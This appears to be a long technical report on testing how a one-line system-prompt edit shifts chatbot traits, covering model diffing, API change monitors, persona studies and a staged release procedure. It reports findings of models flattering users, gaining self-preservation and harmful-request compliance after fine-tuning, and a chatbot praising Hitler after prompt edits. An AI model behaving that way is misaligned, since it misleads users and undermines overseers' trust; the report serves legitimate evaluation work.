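The number of proposals that passed also depended on the second model. For the fact-edited model, an average of 29 proposals per set of prompts passed with Qwen, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini. The same one of the three changes had the largest effects with all three models. Proposing and checking a difference cost about 9 cents, so the 200 proposals in one row of the table would cost about $18, not counting generating the answers.

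### Language models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to compare two sets of answers. It is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature then tends to match something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one with 65,536 features that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only reads the finished answers, so the method works even when the answers come from a closed model. For each feature, the tester calculates:

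difference = share of new answers with the feature − share of old answers with it

A language model then turns the features with the largest differences into readable descriptions.

In one experiment that comes close to a one-line prompt edit, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, both with no system prompt and with one that told it only that it was being evaluated. The share of answers with structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher with the added line, and the share with formal definitions in an academic tone was 18 points higher, though the line contained no instruction to do either. Because the comparison was with an empty system prompt, a neutral line might have produced some of the same effect.

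In their experiments, methods that relied only on language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and compared the two again. In their version, a model lists the differences within each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a model summarizes each group in one sentence. They used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to propose differences and another 500 to check them. They scored each proposed difference in two ways:

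- Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the behavior is stronger in one version's answer than in the other's.
- Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the proposal names the right version.

Reporting both accuracy and frequency distinguishes a rare but serious difference from a common but unreliable one. One of their models was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The proposal that it gave unethical or dangerous advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

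Both methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of models, but the language-model method gave more abstract descriptions. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started using more tables, the language-model method reported that it presented information in tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. The autoencoder method explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation that the language-model method indicated only indirectly. However, only the language-model method detected that the model trained on financial advice wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

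The language-model method is probably the better starting point for a tester worried about hostility or carelessness, because its descriptions are closer to traits. The autoencoder is useful for finding format changes that might be misleading a judge model, but its missing descriptions are a weakness for safety testing. About 4,000 of the features Jiang and colleagues used had no description, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the autoencoder, had removed many of the harmful ones. The autoencoder might therefore be unable to describe an increase in hostility.

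### Choosing prompts that can reveal a difference

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a Gemma 2 9B model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume the user was a woman, and neither method discovered this. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model any occasion to show the assumption, and even on those it rarely did. Both methods instead found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. On the Harry Potter model, 135 contexts about personality revealed nothing, while sentences for the model to complete revealed several faults.

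A long list of discovered differences may therefore still miss the important ones. The prompts should come from real conversations and, as in the battery, include some that put the chatbot under strain. In the persona experiment, Pope and colleagues found that contested statements worked particularly well. Statements opposing LGBTQ rights brought out 87% of the other characteristics, although the instruction to hold that view showed up in only 10% of other contexts. The method can still miss rare failures because it is based on typical answers to single messages.

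### Noticing a change from outside

People outside the company can usually only compare a model's current answers with ones they saved earlier. The shuffling test from Kröger and Barkett flagged every edit they made to Grok 4's prompt. It also worked when the edited prompt described the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, and the auditor asked only general political questions. Across three models, the test flagged 185 of 186 such changes. When the new prompt was openly religious, it flagged 222 of 231. It raised five false alarms in the 183 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

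An auditor who ran the test every week at the 5% threshold should still expect two or three false alarms a year. The test can also detect only differences that its similarity score captures, a limit that *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) notes for a similar procedure, which compares answers to an original and an altered prompt. A score based on meaning might miss a change in tone.

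Cheaper methods use a single token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. They monitored 189 endpoints (each a model offered by one provider) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The providers they asked would not share details.

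Most providers' endpoints don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them, using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the ones that still get different replies. For example, a model might start with "The" about half the time and "It" the other half. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always starts with the same word. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five of these prompts, and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents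 per endpoint per year.

These monitors can't distinguish a new system prompt from new weights or different hardware. Both papers cite Grok's altered prompts in 2025 as a reason for monitoring, but their controlled tests changed only the models' weights, so it is unclear how reliably the monitors would detect a one-line prompt edit. The monitors also query APIs, which bypass the prompt used on X, so a monitor could have reported no change while the chatbot on X was praising Hitler. Auditing a product therefore requires collecting answers from the product itself.

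The auditor also can't tell from a single token which trait has changed. If they have saved full answers to a fixed set of questions, they can run the difference-finding methods on the answers from before and after the alarm. They may find that the chatbot has become more hostile, but they still won't know whether a prompt line caused the change.

### Turning a discovery into a battery item

Suppose the search shows that, with the bluntness line, the chatbot's answers are shorter, more direct and more likely to blame the customer for a fault. The developer wanted the first two changes but didn't anticipate the third. The tester can define blaming the customer narrowly, for example as stating or implying, without evidence, that the customer caused the fault, and write questions in which the cause is unclear. The tester checks these questions for overlap with directness, as with any other battery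 questions, then runs them with both prompts and with several neutral lines.

This fresh run matters because a narrower claim may hold up less well than the original description. Pope and colleagues found that one description of how a model handled statements about narcissism had an AUC of 0.90, but only 0.75 when shortened. The missing details had evidently helped the second model tell the versions apart.

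Some of these shifts can be measured without a judge model. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change in Gemini's formatting by searching the answers for table symbols, and found that the share with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A developer can repeat this kind of search after every later edit with very little compute. Blame is harder to detect with a text search, so measuring it requires a rubric and some human checks. Each trait added to the battery also makes the correction for multiple testing a little stricter for the others, so a harmless shift, such as more frequent tables, may not be worth testing permanently.

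## What experiments show when a prompt asks for one trait

Several teams have prompted models to show one trait and measured how others changed. Their results suggest which traits tend to change together and how large the side effects can be. But most of the prompts describe the trait outright, which makes them stronger than a typical one-line edit, and many of the largest shifts come from training rather than prompting.

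### Raising 24 traits one at a time

In the October 2026 study behind the 24-trait battery, Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in turn and scored the model on all 24. They used four methods:

- **System prompt:** an instruction to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt:** eight questions with answers that show the trait.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** training the model to reproduce 50 such answers.
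- **Reinforcement learning:** letting the model write its own answers and rewarding those that the judge scored high on the trait.

The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B was tested with all four methods. The system-prompt results come from Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, because the base model doesn't take a system prompt.

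This made 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model. The researchers excluded 24 in which the target trait rose by less than 0.2 on their standardized scale, and added 21 fine-tuning runs that successfully lowered a trait. The scale uses the stretched judge scores described earlier:

shift in B = (average stretched score for B after raising A − average before) / standard deviation of B

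A shift of 1 means that a trait's average score moved by one standard deviation of its scores on individual questions. The standard deviation comes from all the runs that used the same method on the same model, so a shift of 0.5 from a prompt is not exactly the same size as a shift of 0.5 from fine-tuning.

In the median run, the other traits shifted about a quarter as far as the target trait (a ratio of 0.27). If a run raised certainty by 2, the other 23 traits would typically move by an average of about 0.5, some up and some down. Runs that moved the target further also tended to move the other traits further. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for each method, including both system prompts and training.

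The ratio is probably a slight overestimate because it ignores the direction of each shift and so includes some noise. With 100 questions per trait, chance alone could produce an average shift of up to about 0.1. That is small compared with 0.5, but it would matter for a weak instruction.

### Whether the pattern carries over

The side effects of the system prompts were similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. Within the same model, the side effects of prompting and supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.58. Trying a prompt on a different model is therefore a better guide to its side effects than fine-tuning the same model for the trait.

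The correlation of 0.83 may give developers who use a closed model some reason to screen prompts on an open one, but it may overstate how similarly the two models associate traits. Both models got the same prompts and questions, and the same judge scored them, which may have made the results more alike. The correlation also includes any shift that happens whatever trait the prompt asks for. If every instruction to adopt a character made both models less attentive to the user, their patterns would correlate even if they associated traits differently.

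In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, changed the choices of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attribute, they calculated how much training had multiplied its effect. When they reworded the prompts, the old and new multipliers appeared to agree closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. After they subtracted the average multiplier, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Most of the apparent agreement arose because training had strengthened or weakened the effects of all the attributes together.

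In the same study, predicting one model's persona effects directly from another's typically gave about 47% less squared error than predicting no effect, which is useful but far from exact. Within each of the six trained models tested, a pattern learned from the old wording of a prompt predicted the effects of the new wording less well than a pattern learned from the new wording. A developer who rewrites a persona prompt should therefore measure its side effects again, even if the new version seems to mean the same thing.

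### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues also looked for traits that rise and fall together. They treated each altered version of a model as if it were a person who had taken a personality test, and applied factor analysis, a standard method in personality research, to 19 of the traits. Three groups emerged, with informal labels here:

| Group | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as those rise |
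|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, flattery, claims of sentience, acquiring resources | – |
| Kindness | Agreeableness, care for the user, concern for animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | – |

Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics didn't clearly belong to any group. The groups were very similar across the three models, scoring at least 0.92 out of 1, while the score for shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But the analysis combined all four methods, so it doesn't show that system prompts alone would produce the same groups. When the researchers used only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait, the data supported only one or two groups.

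Bluntness is not among the 24 traits. If a bluntness line makes a chatbot less agreeable, related traits in the kindness group are worth checking too, including whether the chatbot becomes more punitive, more spiteful and less caring toward the user. Concern for animals, suggested earlier as a control trait, may be a poor choice because it tends to fall along with agreeableness, even though it seems unrelated to bluntness. A drop in it would therefore not show that the line had disturbed the model more generally.

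Some of the groupings are hard to guess. Flattery is grouped with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness, and cooperation is grouped with honesty and following rules. A developer would probably think to check for flattery after asking for a friendlier tone, but perhaps not after asking for more self-confidence.

### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

The most worrying results come from prompts that ask for traits that sound harmless. Each shift in this table is an average over the three models, and the harmful trait rose in all three.

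| Trait raised by supervised fine-tuning | Harmful trait that also rose | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

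All of these figures come from supervised fine-tuning. For system prompts, the paper shows the effects on Qwen3.5-9B only as a color-coded grid, with no matching list of figures. It therefore doesn't establish whether a line such as "Be cooperative" would make a chatbot more willing to help someone harm another person.

A prompt may do less damage than fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning shifted traits in characteristic ways whatever its target, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run aimed at some other trait raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Cooperation training raised compliance by 0.84 and lowered care by 0.52 on average across the three models, so much of its apparent harm may have little to do with cooperation. Qwen's drift was also strongly in the direction of its base version (a correlation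 of 0.88), as if fine-tuning had undone some of its training as an assistant. A prompt can't undo training, because it doesn't change the weights.

The other reason is that directly asking for harmful compliance in the system prompt didn't work. The trait did not rise by as much as 0.2 in either model. A request for cooperation might well have even less effect. But developers train models to resist open requests for harm, and a milder instruction could conceivably get around that training.

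Training on good traits can have good side effects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits and found that alignment improved broadly, including outside the situations used in training. The trained models were also harder to push toward harmful behavior.

### How well anyone could forecast the shifts

Choosing which traits to test involves predicting which ones will shift. Hunter and colleagues measured how well several forecasts correlated with the shifts caused by supervised fine-tuning. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance of correctly saying which of two shifts is higher, assuming roughly normal data. Guessing would give 50%.

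| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average shift from fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best attempts | 0.35 | 62% |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions and scoring rubrics, but not the results. The researchers gave it various theories to reason from, including the persona selection model. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than letting it choose its own approach.

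The human forecast used correlations between traits in people to predict how traits would shift together in the models. It was somewhat more accurate for the pairs most strongly related in people, with a correlation of 0.41. A perfect score was unrealistic because the three models' patterns correlated with each other at only about 0.69.

Training for honesty-humility lowered the models' narcissism by 0.59, close to the human forecast of 0.60. Training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, compared with a forecast of 0.60. Certainty lowered the models' agreeableness scores by 2.2, although the forecast was for almost no effect.

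When the models predicted whether fine-tuning them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, they got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's forecasts.

The average shift from other fine-tuning runs predicted trait changes much better than Claude did, even though the average ignores which trait the training targeted. Knowing which traits usually move was more useful than reasoning about which traits belong together. Ong and colleagues found something similar with steering.

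These forecasts concerned fine-tuning, and the side effects of prompts may be easier to predict, but a developer has little reason to think their own intuition would be more accurate than Claude's. They can reasonably use intuition to add traits to a battery, but not to leave them out. A developer who edits prompts often could also record which traits shifted after each earlier edit, regardless of its purpose.

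### Agreeable personas and flattery

A narrower study, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), tested whether agreeable characters flatter users more, as most people would expect. The researchers wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, each described in a system prompt of 50 to 100 words. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

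Each model first filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire on behalf of each persona. It then answered 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. Software searched the answers for key phrases and scored each answer 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlations in those nine ranged from 0.22 to 0.87. The other four models showed no such link, and in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest, the correlation was −0.48. (The paper's abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33, but the largest in its results is 1.28.)

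This seems to suggest that asking for an agreeable character makes a chatbot flatter users more. But the study also measured each model as a generic assistant without a persona, and that comparison points the other way. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and flattery | Flattery without a persona | Average flattery with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
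| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Average flattery was lower with a persona than with the generic assistant in nine of the 13 models, the same nine in which more agreeable personas flattered more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, personas scored 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.08. A persona two standard deviations more agreeable than average would therefore score about 0.19, which is still only about half the generic assistant's score.

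A developer adding a persona to a plain assistant needs the comparison with the baseline, because the correlation between personas is relevant only when replacing one persona with another. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona may anchor the model's behavior. Alternatively, the generic assistant may already be more agreeable than most of the characters. The scoring may also have contributed, because a search for key phrases could miss agreement expressed in a character's own style.

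The messages asked about opinions, so agreeing with them wasn't necessarily wrong. It's a better measure of willingness to agree than of dishonesty.

### Personality prompts and test scores

Prompts about personality can also change a model's test scores. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used system prompts based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For low conscientiousness, they told the model to match a description of ten adjectives, including "extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". They report detailed results for GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

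Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered all three models' scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on tests the researchers class as safety-related, and it also substantially lowered their general knowledge scores. These drops may not be off-target, because a model told to be extremely careless is following its instructions when it gives careless answers. One of the safety-related tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a lower score on it isn't a loss of safety.

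Extraversion is a better example of a side effect because being outgoing has no obvious connection with being accurate. Prompts for high extraversion lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3. General knowledge scores barely changed. To explain the lower TruthfulQA scores, Fitz and colleagues point to research linking extraversion in people to managing impressions and deceiving for social gain. Their explanation fits the implied-persona hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

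They also tested a prompt that described the model as neither high nor low on any of the five traits. This works somewhat like a neutral-line control, since the prompt has the same form as the others but specifies no particular character. It produced small and mostly positive changes, such as a 3.9-point gain on TruthfulQA for GPT-4.1. Adding a description of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the larger losses alone.

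A prompt for low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3. General knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points in both models, although low conscientiousness alone had reduced them substantially. Adding the other two undesirable traits seems to have prevented most of the damage to knowledge. A tester who measured each trait separately and added up the effects would have expected the extra traits to increase the damage. The researchers used only one style of prompt and warn that small changes in wording could make a large difference, so this result may partly depend on the phrasing.

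### Warmth and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a chatbot warmer changes only the tone of its answers. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, relied mainly on fine-tuning, with a smaller test of system prompts.

The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites and then fine-tuned five models on the whole set. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

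The warm models were wrong more often than the original models on all four tasks, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Warm answers were shorter, but errors still rose by an average of 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The cold style is close to what the customer-service developer wanted from the bluntness line, so the result offers some hope that bluntness needn't make answers less accurate.

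Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed most of the damage.

To test prompting, Ibrahim and colleagues put the same warmth instructions in a system prompt for the original versions of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Accuracy sometimes fell, but by less than after training and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, occurred when the user stated a false belief. These are worst cases, so they aren't comparable to the trained models' averages.

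The researchers describe a cold control only for the trained models, so it is less certain that warmth caused the losses in the prompted models. A long instruction about some other style might have had a similar effect. A developer adding a line about warmth should at least test it on messages from customers who are upset or mistaken.

### What the results mean for the implied-persona hypothesis

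The warmth experiment is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, although most of it concerns training. The warm replies were meant to contain the same facts as the originals, so the models apparently learned to make mistakes without more mistakes in their training data. They made mistakes particularly when a user was sad or mistaken, which is when a warm person might hold back an unwelcome truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this human tendency as one explanation. Another is that people who rated answers during the models' earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness.

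In some training experiments, a cue in the prompt shifts several traits together. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned an invented word during training, and researchers then put that word in its system prompt. The model's scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rose to near the top of the scale, while its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. The scores come from a multiple-choice personality test, so behavior may have changed less. The word also had this effect because of that training, whereas an ordinary line in a prompt relies on associations the model already has.

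In *Story Imprinting*, the experiment with bees and crows, models took on a character's arbitrary habits even when tested with a single question, though less often than in longer conversations. The effect also appeared in base models that got their persona from examples in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the default assistant character.

Several results limit how much the hypothesis can explain. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an AI assistant's psychology in human terms, and the forecasts from human personality are a fair test of this advice. These forecasts predicted the shifts better than chance, but worse than averaging the shifts from other fine-tuning runs. Cooperation training also made models less agreeable and more punitive, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology, although drift may account for some of this.

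The persona account can allow two traits, such as narcissism and honesty-humility, to affect each other by different amounts. Suppose that out of 100 imagined characters, 20 are blunt, 5 are hostile and 4 are both. Selecting the blunt ones raises the share who are hostile from 5% to 20%, while selecting the hostile ones raises the share who are blunt from 20% to 80%. The account would have more trouble explaining a pair in which raising the first trait increased the second but raising the second decreased the first.

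The hypothesis can easily fit different results, as it does with flattery. Flattery rose with agreeableness among Shah and colleagues' personas, but grouped with narcissism and power-seeking in the 24-trait study. Both patterns exist in people, since some flatter to avoid conflict and others to get what they want. Unless a tester says beforehand which kind of flatterer a prompt line should suggest, either result will seem to support the hypothesis.

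Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" because the models changed in ways that partly resemble human personality. They also call it "far from exhaustive" because no forecast was very accurate and the method of raising a trait affected which other traits moved. That judgment seems fair, but differences between methods matter less to someone who only edits prompts. Prompting could select a persona, while fine-tuning could do that and also weaken the effects of earlier training. The two prompted models agreed closely, which fits this idea but could also result from their shared prompts and judge.

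### From a described trait to a one-line edit

An instruction such as "Keep replies friendly" is much weaker than the prompts in these studies. Fitz and colleagues attached "extremely" to every adjective, Shah and colleagues wrote a short biography, and Hunter and colleagues designed each prompt to bring out its trait. These prompts also describe a character, whereas many product instructions only request a way of answering. If the implied-persona hypothesis is right, such requests should have smaller side effects. The study of emotional well-being chatbots likewise found less harm from its milder prompt.

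Based on the 24-trait study's ratio of 0.27, a rough estimate is that a weaker line that moves its target trait by 0.4 will move the other traits by about 0.1 on average. Detecting a shift that small in one trait with 80% power would take about 785 questions, assuming the differences between the two prompts have a standard deviation of 1 across questions. With 100 questions, the smallest shift detectable with the same power would be about 0.28.

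An average across traits can also hide a large shift in one of them, as when training for certainty sharply lowered agreeableness. Some prompt instructions, such as Anthropic's 25-word limit, don't ask for a trait, so we can learn little from these studies about their side effects.

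## Deciding whether a prompt change can ship

Published experiments can suggest where side effects might appear, but a developer still has to measure what a new line does in their own product and decide whether users should get it. A release procedure for a one-line change has six steps:

1. Write down the intended effect and the largest acceptable change in each other trait.
2. If the model's weights are available, compare its activations with and without the line, and add test prompts for any trait that seems to shift.
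3. Run the trait battery on the old prompt, the new prompt and several neutral-line controls.
4. Search the answers for differences that nobody listed.
5. Repeat the most important tests in the full production context.
6. Release the change to a small share of users, with a rule for withdrawing it.

### Setting the rules before the test

Suppose the managers of the customer-service chatbot ask for less padding, and the developer proposes adding "Be direct and blunt" to its prompt. Before generating any answers, the developer writes down the line's purpose and which test results would block its release. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends defining these blocking results because even well-designed tests may otherwise have no effect on what ships.

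On a scale from 0 to 100, the rules might be:

- Directness must rise by at least 10 points, or the line isn't worth adding.
- Carefulness may fall by at most 3 points, because a missing warning can cost a customer a refund.
- Hostility may rise by at most 2 points.
- Warmth may fall by at most 5 points, since cutting padding will probably remove some of it.
- Any of the other 20 traits blocks the release only if its whole confidence interval lies more than 5 points in the harmful direction.

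For carefulness, hostility and warmth, the developer requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the limit. Requiring this of all 23 off-target traits would be impractical. If a harmless line had an 80% chance of passing on each trait, and the results were independent, it would pass on all 23 less than 1% of the time, and the developer would soon start making exceptions.

### What the test costs

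With 24 traits, 100 prompts per trait and five sampled answers per prompt, the battery requires 12,000 answers for each prompt version. Testing five versions (the old prompt, the new prompt and three neutral-line controls) requires 60,000. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, including scoring, that costs $600. If the developer runs 50 conversations at once and each takes ten seconds to answer and score, the test takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

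A cheaper first pass could use 25 prompts per trait, two samples and only the old and new prompts. That takes 2,400 answers, costs $24 and finishes in eight minutes. To see what it would miss, suppose the line's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points, and repeated answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 15. For n prompts and m samples:

standard error = √((8² + 2 × 15² / m) / n)

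| | First pass | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,400 | 60,000 |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 1.24 points |
| Smallest shift detected 80% of the time | 9.5 points | 3.5 points |

The first pass would usually catch a disastrous line before the developer spends $600 on the full test. But it would detect a real 5-point fall in carefulness only about 31% of the time, and without neutral lines for comparison, it couldn't show whether adding any text would have the same effect. A line that passes therefore still needs the full test before it can ship.

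The developer can also save money by testing the neutral lines only on traits that shifted. Testing the old and new prompts takes 24,000 answers. If four traits shift, testing three neutral lines on those traits takes another 6,000, and rerunning the old prompt alongside them takes 2,000. That makes 32,000 answers, a little over half the full budget.

### Four results and four decisions

Suppose the full test gives these results:

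| Trait | Limit | Change from old prompt (90% interval) | Range for neutral lines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Rise of at least 10 | +18 (+16 to +20) | −0.5 to +1 | Wanted |
| Warmth | Fall of at most 5 | −2.5 (−4.5 to −0.5) | −1 to +0.5 | Tolerable |
| Carefulness | Fall of at most 3 | −7 (−9 to −5) | −0.5 to +1 | Blocks release |
| Hostility | Rise of at most 2 | +0.5 (−1.5 to +2.5) | −1 to +0.5 | Inconclusive |

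The line works, since directness rises by well over 10 points. The chatbot also becomes less warm, but the whole interval lies within the limit the developer accepted beforehand. The fall in carefulness blocks the release because even the most favorable end of its interval, −5, is beyond the limit. The gain in directness doesn't make up for it, because a shorter answer doesn't help a customer who loses a refund.

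The neutral lines barely change carefulness, so the request for bluntness probably caused the drop. The developer still bases the decision on the change from the old prompt, because users would experience the whole shift whatever its cause. The neutral lines help the developer choose a remedy. If they had also lowered carefulness by 6 points, rewording the request would be unlikely to help.

Hostility may not have changed, but the data are also consistent with a rise of 2.5 points, so the developer can't approve the line. This was foreseeable, because with a standard error of 1.24, even a line with no effect on hostility has only about an even chance of passing a 2-point limit. Testing another 300 prompts, with five samples per prompt from each version, would take 3,000 answers and raise that chance to about 87%. The developer should judge the new prompts separately, since adding data until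 a result passes makes a false pass more likely. The extra test isn't worth paying for until a revised line has passed on carefulness.

The search for unlisted differences can reuse the answers from the battery. Suppose it suggests that the blunt version offers less often to pass customers to a human agent. Commey calls correct handoffs particularly important in customer support, because too many handoffs overwhelm staff and too few leave frustrated customers with no other way to get help. The developer would write new questions to test for this difference, then replay recorded conversations with the full prompt, retrieved documents and working tools.

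### Rewording, narrowing or dropping the line

The developer next looks for a wording that keeps the directness without losing the warnings. One candidate is "Put the answer in the first sentence, leave out small talk and keep every warning." This asks for a way of answering rather than a blunt character, so it may have smaller side effects. If it raises directness by 12 points and changes carefulness by −0.5, with an interval from −2.5 to +1.5, it passes on both traits, and the developer can run the extra hostility prompts.

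Revising the one line is safer than rewriting the whole prompt. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes software that tests and repairs prompts for business chatbots. In early experiments, a model rewrote the whole prompt after each failure, which often fixed the failing tests but broke others that had passed. Changing only the sections responsible for the failures worked better.

Each rewording gives a harmful change another chance to pass by luck. If five harmful versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The developer should therefore test the final candidate on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

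If no wording works everywhere, the developer can have the application add the line only to certain conversations, such as those about opening hours and order status. This is more reliable than asking the model to decide when to be blunt. But a customer who starts with an order number may go on to ask about opening the casing. The application would then have to remove the line, and the test would have to include such conversations.

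If every version that makes answers direct enough also makes them too careless, the developer should drop the line. There may be other ways to get shorter answers. To deal with Claude's verbosity, Anthropic used model training and changed how the product displays the model's thinking, as well as using the prompt.

### Releasing the change gradually

A canary release gives a change to a small share of users first. Commey's protocol begins with the offline tests, then sends 5–10% of traffic to the new prompt for 24 to 48 hours and rolls back if quality or user satisfaction falls. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a similar sequence for replacing a conversational assistant. The new system first processes requests while the old one still answers users, then takes a little live traffic, then expands by region and language. Operators can roll back just the component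 that failed.

A canary release can detect common problems but will often miss rare ones. Suppose the customer-service chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a day and 2% lead to a complaint. Testing the new line on 5% of them for two days provides 2,000 conversations, enough to detect a rise in complaints to 3% about 80% of the time. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have only an 18% chance of appearing in that sample.

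User feedback can also favor the side effect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a small group of users liked an update to GPT-4o in a trial before its release in April 2025. Offline evaluations also looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favorable results. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fueled their anger. The update involved new training and not just a prompt edit, but if a prompt edit stopped a chatbot from giving warnings, customers might like that too.

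The withdrawal rule for the blunt chatbot should therefore not depend on complaints alone. The developer could have the judge score a sample of live answers for carefulness and withdraw the line if the score falls by more than 3 points. A single confirmed slur might trigger immediate withdrawal while someone investigates. Removing the line won't erase blunt replies from conversations already in progress, and those replies may keep influencing the model.

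### What companies have promised

After a length limit in Claude Code's prompt reduced coding quality in April 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also continue removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will also get a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, which usually means leaving a change in limited use for a while to see whether problems appear. More employees will use the exact public version of the product instead of an internal test version.

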